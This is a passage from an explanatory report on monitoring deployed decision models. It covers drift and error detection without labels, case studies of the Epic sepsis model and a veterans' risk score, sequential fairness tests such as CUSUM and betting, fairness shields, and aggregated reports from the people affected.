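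An organisation can also estimate its error rate from the model's confidence. If 100 decisions have an average stated probability of 0.7 of being right, about 70 should be right, as long as the probabilities are accurate. They can be wrong, as in Amsterdam, where the scores probably overstated the risk for ordinary applicants. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) measures how far confidence-based estimates miss the true figures when the data change. In one test on small photographs with artificial shifts, estimates from the raw confidence missed by an average of about 40 percentage points. The best corrected methods still missed by 8.5 points, which is too much to tell whether an error rate has risen from 10% to 15%.

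A monitor can look for signs that the error rate has risen without estimating the rate itself. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) do this by measuring disagreement between models. They train a model whose final layer describes a range of plausible settings, and draw many slightly different versions of it. They then resample many batches from held-out data from the original population and, for each batch, record the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the main model. This gives a normal range. In use, they do the same with incoming cases and raise an alarm if the highest rate exceeds, say, 95% of those from the held-out batches.

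Nguyen and colleagues tested this on heart disease records, photographs, tissue slides and a hospital dataset for predicting death within 14 days. They report that it raised few false alarms when the data changed harmlessly and was competitive with existing methods at detecting harmful changes. At the 95% setting, a weekly check would still raise two or three false alarms a year if nothing had changed. Because all the versions learned from the same data, they can also all make the same mistake. If the council in the earlier example had trained a model on old water-bill discounts, every version would have agreed on refusing the households that became eligible in April.

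Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict where the first will make large errors, then track the proportion of live cases that it marks as high-error. Their test allows continuous checking, which the next section covers. They tried the method on four public datasets, including house prices and home-equity loans, after creating blind spots in the first model. In one version, they removed 80% of the cases above or below the median of some feature from its training data, then gradually reintroduced such cases to simulate a changing population.

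The second model predicted the size of errors poorly, explaining less than 30% of the variation. It still identified between 40% and 90% of the high-error cases. Usually fewer than a quarter of the cases it flagged were false alarms, though the share reached 40% in some runs. This is encouraging, since ranking cases roughly by risk of error is easier than predicting each error. But the model's training data still included people from the blind spots. An organisation whose labelled data contain no such people could not train the model to recognise them.

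### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

The simplest monitors test whether the inputs have changed, without measuring errors. But inputs can change without making a model less accurate, and a model's decisions can become wrong while its inputs stay the same. With 100,000 applicants in each of two years, and ages that vary by about 16 years around the average, a standard test will usually detect a three-month rise in the average age, though hardly any model would become less accurate because of it. When Australia changed its law on payment cancellations in 2022, the same kinds of job seekers could have gone on missing the same kinds of appointments. A test of the inputs would then have detected nothing, even though the cancellations had become unlawful.

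The veterans' risk score shows that real drift can be hard to interpret. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores from 2016 to 2020 with what happened to the patients in the following months. Among veterans in the top tenth of risk, the share who went into hospital or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The false positive rate rose slightly, adding an estimated 18,288 wrong flags. Nineteen inputs had also shifted, including telehealth use, hospital stays and some laboratory results, but retraining the model without them did not reduce the loss in performance.

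Much of the fall came from a drop in the share of all patients who went into hospital or died, from 3.8% to 3.0%. The score always flags about a tenth of patients, so when there are fewer cases to find, more of the flags are wrong. Even if the model had kept its 2016 error rates, the share of correct flags would have fallen to about 15%. The model caught about 48% of the patients who went on to need hospital or died, both at the start and at the end. It had barely got worse at ranking patients, but its flags had become less reliable for anyone who used them, including the officials who track how many high-risk veterans receive palliative care.

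### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have had years to work through these problems with a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every few minutes. Early treatment of sepsis saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked it on 38,455 hospital stays and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They measured its AUC, the probability that a patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who does not. Random scores would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis and raised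 alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

The gap came mostly from what counted as the correct answer. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official one and discarded scores generated after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that mattered to patients.

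A later study of 77,000 adults shows how much the model's accuracy depends on when it is measured. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time over the whole stay, 62% before they met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that its predictions relied on tests and treatments that doctors had ordered because they already thought the patient might have sepsis. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once.

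In 2022, Epic released a revised version of its sepsis model that hospitals can tune to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital and emergency visits in four health systems. Its AUC was higher than the original's on the same visits, at 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84, and fell only slightly when they excluded scores from after clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But at a setting that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The score threshold needed to catch that share ranged from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a threshold copied from one hospital could miss many cases or raise many false alarms at another.

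Even these results depend on incomplete records of who had sepsis. The study's definition requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient with untreated sepsis is counted as not having it. Doctors also saw the alerts, which might have led them to order more cultures and so record more sepsis among the patients the model flagged. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that the recorded rate of sepsis had not changed significantly. That makes a large effect less likely, though the alerts could have changed which patients were diagnosed without changing the overall rate.

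A model's measured performance also depends on whether it is scored per patient or per prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the revised model, without local tuning, in three hospitals around Boston while its scores were hidden from staff. The AUC was 0.86 when calculated from each patient's highest relevant score, with six false alerts for every true one. It fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one, when predictions were judged hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The hourly figures are closer to what a nurse faces when deciding whether to respond to an alert.

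Many hospitals are not equipped to do this work. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found from a 2024 survey that 53.3% of hospitals using predictive models monitored most or all of them after deployment. About a third (32.6%) did not check most of their models on local data in any of three ways: for accuracy, for bias, or through monitoring after launch. The figures are self-reported, and a hospital that looks at a dashboard once a year could presumably say it monitors its models. Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 organisations were still using the original sepsis model as of August 2025.

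### When nobody recorded the group

An organisation that knows every correct answer may still be unable to measure bias if it never recorded who belongs to which group. Monitoring tools do not remove this obstacle. *FairCanary* (Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson, 2022) describes one that needs no outcomes, but developers must still specify which data identify the groups. The tool sorts each group's scores, divides them into equal-sized bins, and compares the groups' average scores bin by bin. Because it treats any difference in scores as a warning sign, it could raise an alarm about an accurate system if one group really does have greater needs.

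Analysts sometimes guess group membership from surnames or addresses, but even good guesses can hide a large part of a gap. Suppose 1,000 people warrant no flag, 900 in group A and 100 in group B. The system wrongly flags 10% of A and 20% of B, and the guesses are right for 90% of each group. If guessing errors are unrelated to who gets flagged, the measured rates are about 10% for A and 15% for B, so the gap appears to be about 5 percentage points instead of 10.

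| | Guessed to be A | Guessed to be B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Really in A | 810 | 90 |
| Really in B | 10 | 90 |
| Wrongly flagged | 83 | 27 |
| Apparent false positive rate | 10.1% | 15.0% |

Half of the people guessed to be in B are really in A, because A is so much larger, and the apparent gap is 4.9 points instead of 10. The organisation can correct for this by asking a random sample of people which group they belong to. It then adds the shares of correct guesses among people guessed to be in A (98.8%) and in B (50%), subtracts one, and divides the apparent gap by the result, which gives 4.9/0.488, or about 10 points. The correction assumes that wrong guesses are unrelated to wrong flags. If people with recognisably foreign surnames are both easier to classify and more likely to be wrongly flagged than others in their group, the apparent gap could be too large instead of too small.

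Asking people directly is more accurate, but data such as ethnicity, religion and health have special legal protection in the European Union. A new Article 4a of the AI Act permits some use of these data to find and correct bias. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, providers of high-risk systems may process them when this is "strictly necessary" and synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. Providers must limit reuse, keep the data secure, and delete them once the bias is corrected. Deployers of high-risk systems may also use such data to detect biases that could affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination.

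The article does not require anyone to look for bias, and it cannot supply data that nobody collected. The deletion rule may also make monitoring harder, because an organisation that deletes its group data after a correction has to collect them again to check whether the correction lasted.

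## Statistical alarms on live decisions

Suppose a lender has solved the problems of missing outcomes and missing group data, and compares two groups every week. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm when there is no gap between the groups. That is tolerable for a single comparison, but the lender repeats the test on each new week's applications. Even if there is never a gap, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% within 14 weeks and 93% within a year.

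Pooling the data only slows the build-up of false alarms. If the lender re-tests all the cases so far each week, each result overlaps with the last, and the chance of a false alarm is about a third after 50 checks. That chance keeps rising towards certainty as long as the checks continue. The lender could instead divide the 5% false-alarm allowance among the checks, which leaves about 0.1% for each of 52 weeks. A gap would then have to be much larger to trigger an alarm, and the allowance would be used up by the end of the year.

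Two quantities describe how good an alarm is. The false alarm limit is the highest probability that a system with no gap will ever set off the alarm. (For alarms meant to run indefinitely, statisticians usually give the average time between false alarms instead.) The detection delay is the number of cases or weeks between the start of a real gap and the alarm. An organisation that requires stronger evidence gets fewer false alarms but a longer delay, during which the gap harms people in the disadvantaged group.

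### Adding up small excesses

The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is a running score. Each week an analyst adds the measured gap and subtracts an allowance, and resets the score to zero if it would turn negative:

new score = max(0, old score + gap − allowance)

The alarm goes off when the score passes a threshold. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) uses a threshold of 10 points and an allowance of 11 percentage points, which is a common 10-point convention plus one point of slack. A steady gap of 14 points exceeds the allowance by three, so the score rises three points a week and passes the threshold in the fourth week. Narla tested the chart only on a simulated shift whose size was fixed in advance, so the test checks the mechanism but provides no evidence about real drift.

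Commercial tools tend to judge each period separately. According to Narla, Amazon's SageMaker Clarify recalculates bias measures for each scheduled window of live data and sends an alert when the confidence interval falls outside an allowed range. To compare the two approaches, suppose a lender has about 600 applicants a week in each group, and its weekly estimate of the gap between groups has a standard error of 2.5 points. The lender tolerates a gap of 10 points, so an alarm is false if the true gap is exactly 10. The figures are approximate averages.

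| Rule | Weeks between false alarms | Weeks to detect a 12-point gap | Weeks to detect a 14-point gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One week at a time, 95% interval | 40 | 8 | 3 |
| One week at a time, 99% interval | 200 | 26 | 6 |
| CUSUM with Narla's settings | 180 | 10 | 4 |

At a similar rate of false alarms, the CUSUM detects the small, lasting excess in less than half the time the other rule takes. It isn't faster for a sudden gap of 20 points, which either rule would usually catch within a week or two. Raising the CUSUM's threshold from 10 points to 15 is worthwhile here because it makes false alarms about a fifth as common and adds less than two weeks to the delay at 14 points.

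In a smaller office with 60 applicants a week in each group, a chart with these settings would raise a false alarm roughly every seven weeks, because the weekly estimates are about three times as noisy. An organisation therefore has to choose the threshold for its own case numbers and revise it if those numbers change.

### Betting that a system is unfair

An analyst can check a sequential test after every new case without exceeding the test's false alarm limit. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) builds such a test around an imaginary sceptic who bets that a system treats two groups differently.

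She starts with a stake of 1. In each round she takes one new applicant from group A and one from group B, and counts a denial as 1 and an approval as 0. *D* is A's outcome minus B's, so it is 1 if only A's applicant was denied, −1 if only B's was, and 0 if both got the same answer. Before she sees the outcomes, she picks a number *b* between −1 and 1, and afterwards she multiplies her stake by 1 + *bD*. With *b* = 0.26, a stake of 1 becomes 1.26 if only A's applicant is denied and 0.74 if only B's is. She raises the alarm if her stake ever reaches 20.

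If the system denies both groups at the same rate, *D* is as likely to be 1 as −1, so her expected stake after a round equals her stake before it, whatever *b* she picks. Suppose she stops when her stake reaches 20. Because the stake can never fall below zero, her average final stake is at least 20 times the probability of reaching 20. In a fair game, that average can't exceed her starting stake of 1, so the probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. This limit covers the whole future of the game, so she can look as often as she likes. For a limit of 1%, she would wait for a stake of 100.

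How long she waits depends on the gap. Let the system deny 30% of group A and 20% of group B. Only A's applicant is denied in 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of rounds, and only B's in 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. The best fixed bet is the difference between these shares divided by their sum, 0.10/0.38, or about 0.26. The logarithm of her stake then grows on average by

0.24 × ln(1.263) + 0.14 × ln(0.737) ≈ 0.0133

per round. She needs ln(20) ≈ 3.0, which takes about 225 pairs. If the system denies 25% and 20%, the best bet drops to 0.14, the growth rate to 0.0036, and the wait rises to about 840 pairs. Halving the gap has nearly quadrupled the wait.

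These sample sizes take a long time to reach when a group is small. If five applicants a week belong to group A, collecting 225 pairs takes 45 weeks and collecting 840 takes more than three years, however many people are in group B. When group B is much larger, Chugg and colleagues instead compare each new member of group A with the average of group B's recent cases, which removes some of the noise. At denial rates of 30% and 20%, this could cut the requirement to about 110 members of group A, or 22 weeks, but making group B even larger would not reduce it much further.

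Actual waits would be even longer, because the sceptic does not know the best bet in advance. In the published method she starts with *b* = 0 and adjusts it as results come in. Chugg and colleagues prove an upper bound on the average wait, but for a 10-point gap their explicit formula gives more than 100,000 pairs, which is too loose for planning. An organisation would do better to simulate the test on its own denial rates before relying on it.

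A gap that appears late also takes longer to find. Suppose both groups have a denial rate of 20% for the first 200 pairs, and the sceptic bets 0.26 throughout. After those pairs, her stake has typically shrunk to about 0.1. If group A's rate then jumps to 30%, she needs about 400 more pairs instead of 225. An adaptive bet loses less in the quiet period, and Chugg and colleagues prove that drift does not worsen the rate at which the wait grows, apart from constants. The CUSUM avoids the problem because it never falls below zero, but it has no lifetime limit on the chance of a false alarm and will eventually raise one.

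Chugg and colleagues found that the betting test did well against a conventional test repeated on successive batches of credit, census and health insurance data. Without any correction, the repeated test sometimes detected unfairness sooner, but only at settings where it also raised false alarms more than half the time. With a correction that halved the false alarm allowance for each new batch, it was usually slower than the betting test. When they ran a fair model for 400 rounds and then switched to an unfair one, even the corrected test exceeded its false alarm limit in some runs, while the betting test stayed within the limit.

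A sequential test does not show whether the gap has a legitimate cause, such as different incomes. To test for wrongful denials alone, the sceptic would have to draw her pairs from applicants who deserved approval. She usually cannot identify them, because outcomes are known only for applicants who were approved (the "selective labels" problem).

### Tolerated gaps and many groups

Few organisations expect two rates to be identical. To ignore gaps of up to 5 percentage points, the sceptic splits her money between two games, one for each direction, and subtracts 0.05 from the difference in each round. She stops when either game has multiplied its share by 40. For a true gap of 10 points, the best-case wait rises from 225 pairs to about 1,100, because only the excess over the tolerated gap now contributes to her expected winnings. A regulator who writes a tolerance into a rule can therefore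 make enforcement several times slower.

With more than two groups, she can also play several games at once if she raises the alarm threshold. Chugg and colleagues suggest putting the groups in a row and comparing only neighbours. Eight groups then need seven games, each with an alarm at 7 × 20 = 140. If two neighbouring groups differ by 10 points, the wait rises only from 225 pairs to about 370.

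However, the shortcut can fail badly when differences build up gradually. Suppose the eight denial rates climb in equal steps from 20% to 30%. Neighbours then differ by only about 1.4 points, and a game between them would take around 16,000 pairs. Comparing every group with every other requires 28 games and an alarm threshold of 560, but the game between the two extremes would end after about 475 pairs. The number of pairs needed grows only with the logarithm of the threshold, so extra comparisons add little delay, while a small gap always takes many pairs to detect. It is therefore usually better to include the comparisons where a large gap is plausible.

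### Monitors that estimate the gap

A stake of 20 is evidence that a gap exists, but it doesn't measure the gap's size. In *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues built runtime monitors, programs that track a live system's decisions and update a confidence interval for the gap after each one, at a chosen confidence level. They describe lending as a chain of events in which an applicant from some group arrives, the bank approves or refuses, and an approved borrower repays or defaults. The monitor counts how often each event follows another and combines the resulting probabilities into the fairness measure the user has specified, such as the gap in approval rates or the amount that qualified students spend on tuition to get into a college. In the experiments, an update took less than a millisecond on average.

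The monitor works without knowledge of the bank's model, but it assumes that the probabilities of moving from one event to the next stay fixed. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a decision-maker that changes over time, for example through retraining. The assumption is a strong one for a tool meant to monitor systems in use.

A later paper, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, offers two kinds of guarantee. A pointwise monitor is right with 95% probability at any one moment. A uniform monitor has a 95% probability of being right at every moment, including all future ones. Somebody who watches continuously and acts on the first bad reading needs the uniform kind, for the same reason that the weekly lender could not rely on a 5% test. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, give formulas for the simplest case,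 the denial rate of a single group whose rate never changes:

| Decisions observed | Pointwise margin | Uniform margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | ±9.4 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | ±3.1 points |

Allowing checks at any time more than doubles the margin of error. The margin is even wider for a gap between two groups, because both rates are uncertain.

Monitors that see only part of the process, such as the applicant's group but not the credit score, must also assume that the system has settled into its long-run pattern, and they need a bound on how quickly it settles. Cano and colleagues illustrate why with two biased coins. The lending equivalent is a bank that switches at long, random intervals between refusing 90% of applicants and refusing 10%. Its long-run refusal rate is 50%, but a monitor that assumed a constant rate and started during a strict period would confidently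 report a rate near 90%.

*Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, by Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, covers decisions that change the people they affect, rather than assuming a fixed population. For example, a default lowers a borrower's credit score and so the average for the borrower's group. The monitor tracks the difference between two groups' average scores, and took about 3 microseconds per update in a simulated bank. In that simulation, a bank that maximised its reward had a smaller long-run disparity in scores than one that gave creditworthy applicants in each group the same chance of a loan. A one-off test of the second bank's approvals would have missed the larger disparity in scores.

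The method allows the population to change, but it requires a known rule, called a change function, for how much each event moves the group average. In the simulation, a repayment always added one point to a score and a default removed one. A real lender would have to estimate this rule, and the monitor's guarantee would no longer hold if the estimate were wrong.

Some questions cannot be answered without assumptions of this sort. Counting is enough to find the gap in the decisions already made, but Cano and colleagues show that no monitor can guarantee anything about the long-run rate if the system may change in any way. A bank could treat two groups identically for a million applications and then refuse everyone in one of them. Until then, its record would look the same as that of a bank that never stops treating them identically. The present rate also cannot be determined if the rule may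 change before every applicant, since each version of the rule would make only one decision.

### When the model changes during the audit

The betting test stays valid when a deployed model is updated, because it tests the hypothesis that the gap is zero at every moment, whichever version is running. However, an alarm does not show which version caused it.

*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) addresses the case where the owner may want to replace a model during a thorough audit, which can take months. Yan and Zhang's earlier approach had the owner keep the model's answers on the audit cases unchanged, which in practice meant hardly changing the model at all. Ajarra and Basu let the owner announce a family of possible replacements, such as all neural networks of a certain design. The auditor uses a sample of the current model's decisions to estimate its statistical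 parity gap (the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions), then looks for replacements with the same gap. The auditor has to find one such replacement in a weak audit and all of them in a strong audit.

The number of cases required depends on how varied the family of models is. Variety is measured by counting only the differences between models that affect the gap between groups. For example, a straight line through a scatter of points can divide three people into approved and refused in eight ways. If two of them belong to one group and one to the other, those eight ways produce only five different gaps. Auditing the gap therefore needs somewhat less information than learning the model, though for weak audits the reduction is only by a constant factor. Halving the permitted error still quadruples the required sample, and no sample is large enough for a family of unlimited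 complexity.

For 1,000 candidate models, an error of 5 points and 95% confidence, the formula for a weak audit gives about 86,000 decisions. Measuring one fixed model's gap with the same precision takes around 570 people per group, at denial rates of 30% and 20%. The formula gives an upper limit on the number of decisions needed. In tests, 1,000 decisions were enough to estimate the gap to within about 2.3 points on criminal justice data and 0.8 points on student data. Even with more data, a replacement model with the same gap may refuse entirely different people, so an approved update could introduce errors that the gap does not reflect.

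A simpler option for an organisation that can run the new model itself is to keep a frozen copy of the original and score the same new cases with both. If the gap widens for both versions, the population has probably changed, but if it widens only for the updated one, the update caused it. Barcelona's employment agency had no such copy, which is partly why nobody could explain the narrowing gap in its shortlists.

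Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, found that even this comparison can mislead. Auditors usually report the size of a gap without its direction, and noise inflates that size, most of all when the true gap is near zero. In one example, the frozen model approves 50% of both groups, and the updated one approves 50% and 55%, so updating has widened the gap by 5 points. With 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, noise adds about 2 points to the frozen model's gap and almost nothing to the updated model's. The measured increase therefore averages only 3 points. Averaging over ten periods makes the estimate steadier but doesn't reduce this error, though having more people in each period would.

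The choice of statistical method also affects how often an audit reaches the wrong conclusion. In 2,000 simulated audits, Ceross and Zhu replaced one standard way of building an interval with another, using the same data and intervals of the same width. Correct conclusions rose from 78 to 376, but wrong ones rose from 3 to 43, including 13 that updating had reduced the gap when it had not. Among audits that reached any conclusion, the share that were wrong rose from about 4% to 10%. A manager who chose the method that reached more conclusions would therefore have chosen the less reliable one. Ceross and Zhu also recommend reporting each group's own rates, because a gap can shrink when the better-treated group is treated worse.

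### Shields that change decisions

All the methods so far leave decisions unchanged until somebody responds to the alarm. A fairness shield, a program between the model and the final decision, can itself reverse individual outcomes to keep a measured gap within a limit. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) develops shields that guarantee the gap is within the limit at the end of a set number of decisions, while keeping the penalty for reversals as low as possible.

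Suppose a lender decides applications in batches of 20, ten from each group, and allows the number of denials in the two groups to differ by at most two per batch. After 18 decisions, the model has denied five of nine applicants in group A and two of nine in group B. The only way to stay within the limit is to approve the last applicant from A and deny the last one from B, so the shield will make those decisions whatever the model recommends.

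A good shield is designed to avoid this position. The lender assigns a penalty to each reversal, perhaps a low one for borderline applicants and a high one for clear cases. In the method Cano and colleagues describe, the program calculates the lowest expected total penalty from every possible point in the batch, treating any ending outside the limit as an infinite penalty. It reverses a decision whenever that lowers the expected total. In the example, it might have approved a borderline applicant from group A much earlier to avoid refusing a strong one from group B at the end. A milder version intervenes only when the chance of finishing within the limit without intervention falls below a chosen level.

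To calculate these costs, the shield needs the exact probabilities of who will apply next and what the model will decide, as Henzinger and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper. An organisation that knew these probabilities would have less need for a monitor. Decisions that meet the limit in every batch can also exceed it over several batches combined, as a counterexample from Cano Córdoba shows. This can happen when the mix of applicants changes. If a lender denies 45 of 90 applicants from group A and 4 of 10 from group B in one batch, then 1 of 10 and 0 of 90 in the next, the gap in denial rates is 10 percentage points in each batch but 42 points over the two together.

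The last applicant from group B has a more basic complaint. The model approved her, and she lost the loan because of her group and her place in the queue. Someone with an identical file who applied a day earlier may have got one. Any cut-off also separates people who are nearly alike, as a defender of shields could reply, but it gives the same answer to the same score every time. Cano and colleagues mention a gentler alternative, a separate score threshold for each group, which treats equal scores within a group alike but controls the gap only on average. Both shields and separate thresholds use group membership to decide individual cases, which discrimination law may not permit.

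Shields also make a faulty model harder to notice, because the final decisions stay within the limit however bad the model's recommendations become. An organisation that uses a shield should run its alarms on the model's original recommendations and count how often the shield reverses them. If reversals rise from two in every hundred decisions to ten, the organisation should investigate the cause.

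## Reports and appeals from the people affected

Automated monitoring of live decisions can use only the facts that an organisation records, and the people affected often know others. Suppose a credit agency has merged Maria's file with another woman's, and a lender refuses her. The lender's dashboard shows only another refusal, but Maria can see at once that some of the debts in the file are not hers.

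But Maria cannot see anybody else's file. Her refusal letter would look the same whether a clerk mistyped a number, which may affect only her, or the agency's software merges records whenever two people share a name and a year of birth, which may affect thousands of people.

Aggregated individual reporting is a way to find out which it is. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, define it by three parts:

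- People report their own experiences with one named system, such as a particular bank's lending model.
- An administrator combines the reports as they arrive and looks for patterns over time.
- Certain patterns lead the administrator to act, for example by investigating, withdrawing an update or starting a legal case.

Two American databases show the difference between answering complaints individually and looking for patterns across them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank and requires a response. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from the complaints as a whole, although academics who analysed them together found troubling trends. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) collects reports of ill effects after vaccination, and its staff watch for any effect reported unusually often with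 one vaccine. Requiring a response may be better for somebody with a wrong bank charge, but looking for patterns is better at revealing that the bank has made the same mistake with thousands of customers.

The algorithm's provider, its deployer or an outsider can collect reports from the people affected. A provider can fix the algorithm but can also withhold the findings. Outsiders can publish what they find, though they have no access to the code. In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people who did not speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it changed anything as a result.

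### Inferring risk from who reports

A raw count of reports is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many harmed people stayed silent. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this by comparing a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who dealt with the system. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, 1,000 of them in group G, and receives 400 reports, 70 of them from G. G makes up 10% of applicants but 17.5% of reports, so it is over-represented by a factor of 1.75.

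That could mean that G suffers more harm, or that its members are quicker to report. To separate the two, the method uses the report-to-incidence ratio, which is the number of reports divided by the number of people harmed. (It can exceed 1, because people who were not harmed may report too.) Write *ρ* for the ratio across all applicants and *ρ*<sub>G</sub> for the ratio within the group. By Bayes' rule,

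over-representation = P(report | G) / P(report)

The chance of a report is the chance of harm multiplied by the report-to-incidence ratio, so

over-representation = (*ρ*<sub>G</sub> / *ρ*) × (P(harm | G) / P(harm))

The last fraction is the relative risk, the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. If over-representation is at least *β*, and the group over-reports by a factor of at most *b*, then

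relative risk ≥ *β* / *b*

In the example, if the group over-reports by at most 1.25 times, its relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, so its members suffer harm at least 40% more often than the average applicant. Suppose the system harmed 800 of the 10,000 applicants, or 8%. The overall ratio of reports to harmed people is then 400/800 = 0.5. If G's ratio is 1.25 times as high, or 0.625, its 70 reports correspond to 112 harmed people, or 11.2% of the group, which is 1.4 times the overall 8%.

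The lender needed the figure of 1.25, which the reports cannot provide, but it did not need to know that 800 people had been harmed. If the group actually over-reports by a factor of 1.75 rather than 1.25, its risk is only average.

With further assumptions, the same data can also give a minimum rate of harm. Suppose a group is over-represented 1.5 times among the reports, its unharmed members report as often as the average applicant, and its harmed members report twice as often. Then at least half the group must have been harmed. If harmed members report ten times as often, the minimum drops to about 6%. Because the result depends so heavily on the assumed reporting rates, they should be quoted with it.

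The comparison can also miss problems that affect large groups. Even if a group that makes up 60% of applicants filed every report, its share of reports would be only 1.67 times its share of applicants, so a test with a threshold of 1.75 would never flag it.

### How many reports it takes

Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried the method on two datasets for which later research had identified the groups that were harmed. They tested each group as reports arrived, using sequential tests like those in the previous section, and set a 10% limit on the chance of ever wrongly flagging any group.

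The first dataset was the VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in 2021. The researchers defined 29 groups by sex and age. Official coverage figures gave sex and age separately, so they multiplied the two shares to estimate each group's share of vaccinated people. With the threshold at double representation, the betting version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Raising the threshold to triple representation delayed the first alarm only to the 80th report, on 5 April.

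The method might have saved months, because researchers who analysed the reports at the time took longer to reach the same conclusion. But somebody had to know to search for myocarditis, which doctors' case reports had already suggested. The reports also happened to arrive in a slightly favourable order. When Dai, Gradu and colleagues shuffled them 100 times, the betting test raised an alarm by the hundredth report in only about 80 of the runs.

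The second experiment used 2019 mortgage applications to three large US lenders, covering about 183,000 applicants in 115 groups defined by sex, race and age. Applicants counted as harmed if they were refused despite a healthy ratio of debt to income, though such a refusal is not always wrong because lenders also consider factors such as credit history. No real reports existed, so the researchers simulated three patterns of reporting. In the first, 90% of refused applicants with healthy finances complained, falling to 10% of those who were struggling. In the second, every refused applicant complained, and the third roughly reversed the first. The table gives the average number of reports before the betting test's first alarm, with the true relative risk of the flagged group in brackets.

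| Over-representation tested | Healthiest report most | Everyone refused reports | Struggling report most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 times | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 times | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 times | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 times | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

(In one of the 100 runs behind the figure of 16,425, the test had not stopped after 40,000 reports.)

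The flagged groups were worse off even when most complaints came from people whom a lender might reasonably refuse, which is the best evidence for the method so far. But in every simulation a large share of refused applicants complained, and real people rarely do. If one refused applicant in a hundred reported, regardless of finances, collecting 519 reports would take about 52,000 refusals, and the strictest test in the same column would take about a million. A national lender could run the mildest test, but a town council would have too few refusals.

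### When reporting rates differ

The bound depends on *b*, and 1.25 is an optimistic value. In the mortgage simulations, the group that over-reported most did so at 1.4 times the average rate in the first pattern, 2.3 times in the second and 2.7 times in the third. Nobody was lying or campaigning; this happened because some groups contained more refused applicants with weak finances, who also reported. If *b* is 2.7, a group over-represented 1.75 times could have a relative risk of only 0.65, well below average.

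Under-reporting causes the opposite mistake, in which the test misses real harm. Suppose a group suffers harm at 1.75 times the average rate, but its members are half as likely as average to report it, perhaps because they fear losing a benefit or cannot read the form. The group's over-representation is 0.5 × 1.75, or about 0.88, so it looks slightly safer than average and the test will never flag it. An alarm is therefore evidence of harm if *b* is right, but the absence of an alarm does not show that a group is safe. An organisation can learn something about reporting rates by phoning a random sample of refused applicants in each group, asking what happened and checking whether they had reported it.

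A campaign can also set off the alarm. If group G had filed 40 of the lender's 400 reports, in line with its share of applicants, 40 more from an online campaign would raise its total to 80 out of 440, or 1.8 times that share. Accepting only one report per application number would keep outsiders from joining in, but it would not stop genuine applicants from acting together. Often it shouldn't, because a tenants' union that urges its members to report real faults produces the same surge as a group of pranksters. The administrator has to read a sample of the files to tell which it is.

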